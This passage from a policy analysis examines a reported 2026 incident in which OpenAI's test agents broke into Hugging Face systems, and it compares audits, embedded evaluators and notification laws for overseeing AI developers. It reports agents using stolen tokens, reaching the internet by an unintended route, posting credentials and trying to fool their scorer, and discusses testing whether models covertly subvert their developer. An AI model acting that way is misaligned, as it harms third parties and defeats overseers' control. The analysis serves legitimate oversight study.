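| Gemini test | About 110 to 140 days from the test to confirmation | Unclear; a press report came before confirmation | Unclear |

The delays aren't strictly comparable, because the Medicare figure runs until the government heard, while the Anthropic and Gemini figures run until a public statement. They also don't show how long a developer knew before reporting. If the developer found the Medicare access in its logs on 9 September, it monitored badly but reported promptly, whereas if it found the access in June, it withheld the news for almost twelve weeks. The Australian inquiry would need the developer's internal alerts to tell which happened, because the portal's own records probably don't show when the developer found out.

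### Would an identifier have named OpenAI?

An identifier on outgoing requests might have helped most on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. That day, agents on an unrelated OpenAI task found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. The requests went out through a web gateway that OpenAI controlled, which could have marked them as coming from an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face might then have asked why an AI company's agent was using other people's tokens.

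In July the agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI hadn't intended, so their requests would have lacked any mark added at the gateway. An agent that was supposed to add its own mark could have left it out. Hugging Face could have refused all unmarked requests, but that would have shut out its human users too, and the agents were using those users' tokens.

Hugging Face had one such clue, the name of OpenAI's server. It is unclear when the company found the name or whether anyone recognised it before 20 July. A public directory linking server names to the responsible security staff might have helped Hugging Face follow it up, with little loss of privacy for anyone.

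### A shared log that nobody searches

OpenAI had the evidence it needed on its own servers by 5.04 a.m. UTC on 11 July, because agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on the message board there. Staff made the connection nine days later, from copies in the outside storage account. Sending the board's contents to a shared log would have created a second record that somebody still had to search, and would have put stolen credentials in one more place.

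A quick way to ask AI companies for a search would probably have done more. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have sent the main companies distinctive text from the attack, such as credentials it had already cancelled, and asked them to look for it, a simple version of the canary method described earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI might have found a match that day and stopped its tests before agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July.

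If an outside witness had kept a signed root of the message board every few minutes, as part of a tamper-evident log, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the board before OpenAI made its copy. The log would not have helped them tell fake results from real ones, because it would have preserved both.

### When would a duty to notify begin?

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day OpenAI found it, and told the public the next day. This was well within the 72 hours that New York's law will normally allow for incident reports, so a legal deadline that starts when a company knows its agents have harmed someone would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

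If developers had been required to report within 72 hours when agents took administrator control of one of their systems, the alert of 5 July would have produced a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. A regulator could then have asked why the tests had resumed. A duty based on harm to outsiders wouldn't have applied, because the responders knew only of damage inside OpenAI. But requiring reports this early would bring in many about failures that never hurt anyone, and a small office might not read the important one in time.

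In the Medicare case, a 72-hour notification deadline could have brought the news up to 81 days sooner if the developer found the access immediately, but it would have made no difference if nobody looked until September. A duty to notify therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor, since otherwise a company can avoid reporting by not checking.

None of these measures would have corrected the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's responders had an alert, knew which test had caused it and had seen the message board. They needed someone with the authority and willingness to stop the test. OpenAI now says it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is the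 company's own judgment, made with hindsight.

### Good records, and who could demand them

There are fairly strong reasons to rely on developers' own logs. Using OpenAI's records, outsiders could trace almost every message they sampled to the agent that wrote it. The records also contained agent reasoning that no victim or cloud company could have captured. Detailed reports appeared 44 days after the attack ended, whereas the SEC and CFTC took nearly five months to report on a market crash that lasted minutes. OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed that it was responsible, which Hugging Face's public notice had not hinted at.

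But Hugging Face couldn't have demanded any of this. It went to the police, but it had no suspect for them to question. If OpenAI had kept quiet on 20 July, Hugging Face would have had only a server name and a storage account to work from, which might or might not have been enough. The users whose tokens the agents used were in an even weaker position. The outside investigators also depended on OpenAI for every transcript. They admit that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

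Knowing the source also didn't settle who should answer for the damage. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, but that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988. He also suggested that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Between 16 and 20 July, the public could not rule out a Chinese origin.

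On balance, the quality of OpenAI's logs is a good reason to base oversight on developers' records, but not to let developers decide who sees them. Shortly before its staff began work at OpenAI, METR argued for broader independent investigations that would also examine whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The investigation at OpenAI took six days on site, whereas METR had acknowledged, according to The Decoder, that a full one could take weeks or months.

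## Audits, embedded evaluators and government channels

After the July intrusion, OpenAI chose its outside investigators and decided what they could read. Other forms of outside scrutiny have since appeared. European officials can demand documents and test models themselves. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California will recognise auditors but won't require developers to hire them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators, with encouragement from the White House. The American and Chinese governments have a channel for discussing AI incidents.

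| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | What access the developer owes | Who receives the findings | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, then the model itself if those don't suffice | The Commission | Little so far; the Commission hasn't named the companies it questioned | Orders to fix the problem, fines, restriction or recall |
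| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, then the state in redacted form | A summary and the redacted report | A fine, if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing under this law | The developer | Nothing under this law | The audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk staff can see | Anthropic and the public | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | Bad publicity; Anthropic decides what to change |
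| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI and, in part, the public | Reports, with redactions | Bad publicity; OpenAI decides what to change |
| White House accord | The company | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No legal penalty |
| US–China channel | Nobody; it has no examiner | Nothing | The other government | Probably little | Diplomatic pressure |

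### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, and the Commission can evaluate models before their release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Pre-release evaluation could matter because most of the agents on OpenAI's message board in July ran on an internal research model.

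The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may well have seen the requests. In one set, the office asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

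It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler says these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a false answer. A request to a model provider must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a partial answer would be risky whatever the request's title.

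Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. But Mondaq gives that number for the requests about training data. Neither account suggests that the Commission has found a violation.

If a company's answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments for this purpose. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 scientific experts. Asked about OpenAI's agents at a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

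These powers fit single models better than groups of agents. The AI Office oversees a model's provider and any AI system that the same provider builds on the model, while national authorities oversee most other systems. If an AI developer's own shopping agent and a retailer's agent running on a rented model caused harm through their interaction, the AI Office would be responsible for the developer's agent and a national authority for the retailer's, and each would have only part of the evidence unless they worked together.

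### Illinois audits the developer's promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, it is the first American state law to require independent safety audits of the most powerful AI developers, and it passed the state's House 110 to 0. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York. A developer above both thresholds must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

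The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare this year's records with last year's, or to defend a disputed finding later.

The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It could therefore set a lenient threshold, keep to it and pass. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and whether senior staff have the power to enforce them, which could expose failures like OpenAI's decision of 27 June not to stop its test.

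Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to have one sometimes.

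Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the largest possible first fine would be 0.2% of revenue.

Illinois also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion at Hugging Face would probably not have met any of these tests. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially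 greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to fool their scorer might have qualified, though a company's lawyers could have disputed this well past the 72-hour deadline.

### California recognises auditors but doesn't require audits

California's SB 813 changed almost completely before it became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the successive versions. In an early one, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Certification would have partly shielded developers from lawsuits, so they would have been keen to get it and perhaps to find a lenient certifier.

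Legislators then replaced this with a state AI commission, and later dropped the commission. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may accept normal fees from the companies they assess, but the companies must not control their conclusions.

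No developer has to hire a designated auditor. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is now relevant but not conclusive. These auditors report to the state every year on their own methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but not on what they found in the companies they examined. In a California State Senate press release that calls the framework voluntary, State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says California acted because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

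A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an AI audit for compliance with state law must register first. People can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove a dishonest auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

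Legislators weakened this bill's rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final digest mentions a ban only while the person is taking part in the audit, along with a general duty to avoid conflicts of interest. An auditor hoping for a job at an AI company could therefore audit it leniently and apply as soon as the audit ended, unless the agency's regulations or the general duty prevented it. The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the digest mentions no duty to publish it.

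### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can examine how it trains, monitors and uses a model. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release.

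Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain work from this argument, but the events of July support it.

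Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But in negotiations, both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

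Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

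1. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on this basis.
2. At the second level they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
3. The third level adds employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

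Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they covered. This is a good safeguard against excessive redaction.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The imperfection is important because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, who works for an authority that can order changes.

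OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

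Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

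Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

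The rule about contacts is especially awkward after October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC article reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, engineers who saw this happen will probably be more hesitant to tell an assessor about a fault.

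### The White House accord and the US–China channel

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord calls for each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. It does not specify who will pay them, how much access they will get or whom they will report to. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the accord calls for so little, a company can comply with it and still fall short of what its chief executive promised.

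Four days earlier, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Unlike an audit, such a channel gives each government someone to call when an AI system from one country appears to have caused harm in the other.

A government channel can carry only what a government knows. Had Washington used such a channel on 17 July, it could have asked Beijing whether a Chinese company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Beijing could truthfully have said no, and neither government would have been closer to tracing the break-in to OpenAI, whose own staff hadn't yet made the connection. The question might still have been worth asking if it stopped either side from acting on a wrong guess.

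### One dangerous capability, three routes

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network and shut down its equipment without human help, although the model hasn't attacked anyone.

Under the Illinois law, the evaluator is an auditor who came across the test results while checking whether the developer had followed its safety framework. The developer learns of the finding first. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to warn the state, and the 72-hour duty doesn't apply because a capability isn't an incident. If the developer receives the report on 1 June, it has until 1 July to publish a redacted version, which would probably omit the details for cybersecurity reasons. The state might hear sooner through the confidential summary of internal risks that large developers must normally send every three months. But having a dangerous model isn't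 in itself a violation, so the attorney general could fine the developer only for conduct that is, such as ignoring its own framework or misleading the public about the risk.

If the evaluator is on METR's team at Anthropic, the company's risk staff would probably learn of the finding within hours, because they work alongside the team. METR could then publish its conclusion without permission. Anthropic could remove technical details in the agreed categories, and METR could say whether it thought the removals were fair. State and federal officials might read about the finding at the same time as the public. They would need legal power from another source to delay the release, since METR has none.

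An Apollo assessor at OpenAI could also publish a finding from its own tests, but OpenAI could ask it to withhold some of the evidence. If the assessor had only an employee's word for the capability, Apollo would need confirmation before publishing. What the public learned would therefore depend on where the evidence came from, even though the danger to hospitals was the same.

The finding would have to go through the most steps to reach the US–China channel. Someone would first have to tell the American government, which would then decide whether to tell China. It might prefer not to, because it would be informing a rival about a powerful weapon and about weaknesses in hospital networks that the model could exploit. A channel for incidents also may not cover test results. If the model later escaped and attacked a hospital in Shanghai, the American government would have a much stronger reason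 to call, but the warning would come too late for that hospital.

### Who should choose the examiner?

Developers and officials who prefer voluntary review say it can begin immediately and adapt as people learn. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and has been unwilling to slow the industry's growth. OpenAI argues that good practice for embedded assessments has yet to emerge and that its pilot will help establish it. Supporters of voluntary review have a strong case on speed. METR had started work inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge, while Illinois will not require its first audits until almost 18 months after signing its law. METR also has deeper access than the Illinois law guarantees any auditor.

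Critics reply that a company can offer less whenever it likes. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI hired credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but thinks it appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms and often approves their team members. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful, as the investigators of the July intrusion admitted about themselves.

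Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include financial independence, which is hard to reconcile with its choice of Accenture. Non-profits that use their own funds avoid this conflict but can't afford to inspect every company.

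Supporters of statutory inspection compare self-policing to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without approval. Europe provides some evidence for their view. The European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had stayed away from its informal talks and can fine them for misleading answers, whereas an embedded evaluator can't do anything about a company that never invites one. This difference matters a lot because the companies that refuse voluntary review may be those that need it most.

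But a law doesn't by itself make an examiner independent. Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, much as Anthropic chose Accenture, and California leaves the whole decision to the developer. The Commission picks its own examiners, but its test environments were still under construction in September, and it may struggle to attract people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect. A law that made developers pay into a common fund, from which a regulator hired the examiners, would address several of these problems, but none of the American laws discussed here does this.

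Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests making either kind of review more useful by having developers state specific safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each claim and publish the result. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this model, with claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use," which one clear counterexample would refute. Readers could also see which claims the evaluator couldn't test, and a legislature could later require developers to make such claims.

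### Secrets and collusion

AI companies fear that an evaluator will carry valuable information to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since even a single training technique can be very valuable, and it is why Anthropic withholds its architecture. But the same information may be necessary for judging a model's risk, and Anthropic says it will generally try to share details when a question depends on them.

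Information leaks could also help the companies collude, a risk that Critch and Krueger raised. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless evaluator could reveal each company's plans to the other without the companies speaking. California's SB 813 requires working groups on audit standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. The state agency convenes the groups and must report their findings to the legislature, which should make a secret agreement harder, though the agency can't control what the engineers discuss privately.

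METR's main protection at Anthropic is that nobody outside the evaluation team can see its work, including METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets and makes collusion less likely, but it prevents the evaluators from noticing problems that arise between companies. If agents from Anthropic and OpenAI began passing stolen credentials to one another, the evaluators at each company might see half of the exchange and be unable to show it to the other team. An agreement could let the teams compare a few specific items in an emergency, such as the text of a suspicious message or a cancelled password, without giving either team access to the other company's models.

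### Who has no seat

Most countries have no part in any of these arrangements. Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state bodies, but the act doesn't mention foreign governments. An AI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, yet Australia would have no right to an audit report from Illinois or a briefing from METR, and it isn't a party to the US–China channel. EU countries are better placed because the Commission can act for all of them, at least on models that companies offer in the EU.

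Companies that agents have harmed don't fare much better. The Illinois act gives them no right to sue, according to Carahsoft. Under the European rules, they can use a new complaint tool. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel, but it is for businesses that build on someone else's model, and a business that suffers an attack may never have used the model involved. Hugging Face is an exception, since Anthropic is in early talks with it about becoming an evaluator. It would bring useful experience of being attacked, but it would serve at Anthropic's invitation.

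Members of the public can report incidents in Illinois, but the state is required to review only developers' reports. From 2029, it will publish an annual summary without names. The public can also read what METR and Apollo publish but has no say in which questions these evaluators ask.

For now, the public's best representative may be California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November. He alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including the Slack messages that none of the assessors OpenAI chose can read.
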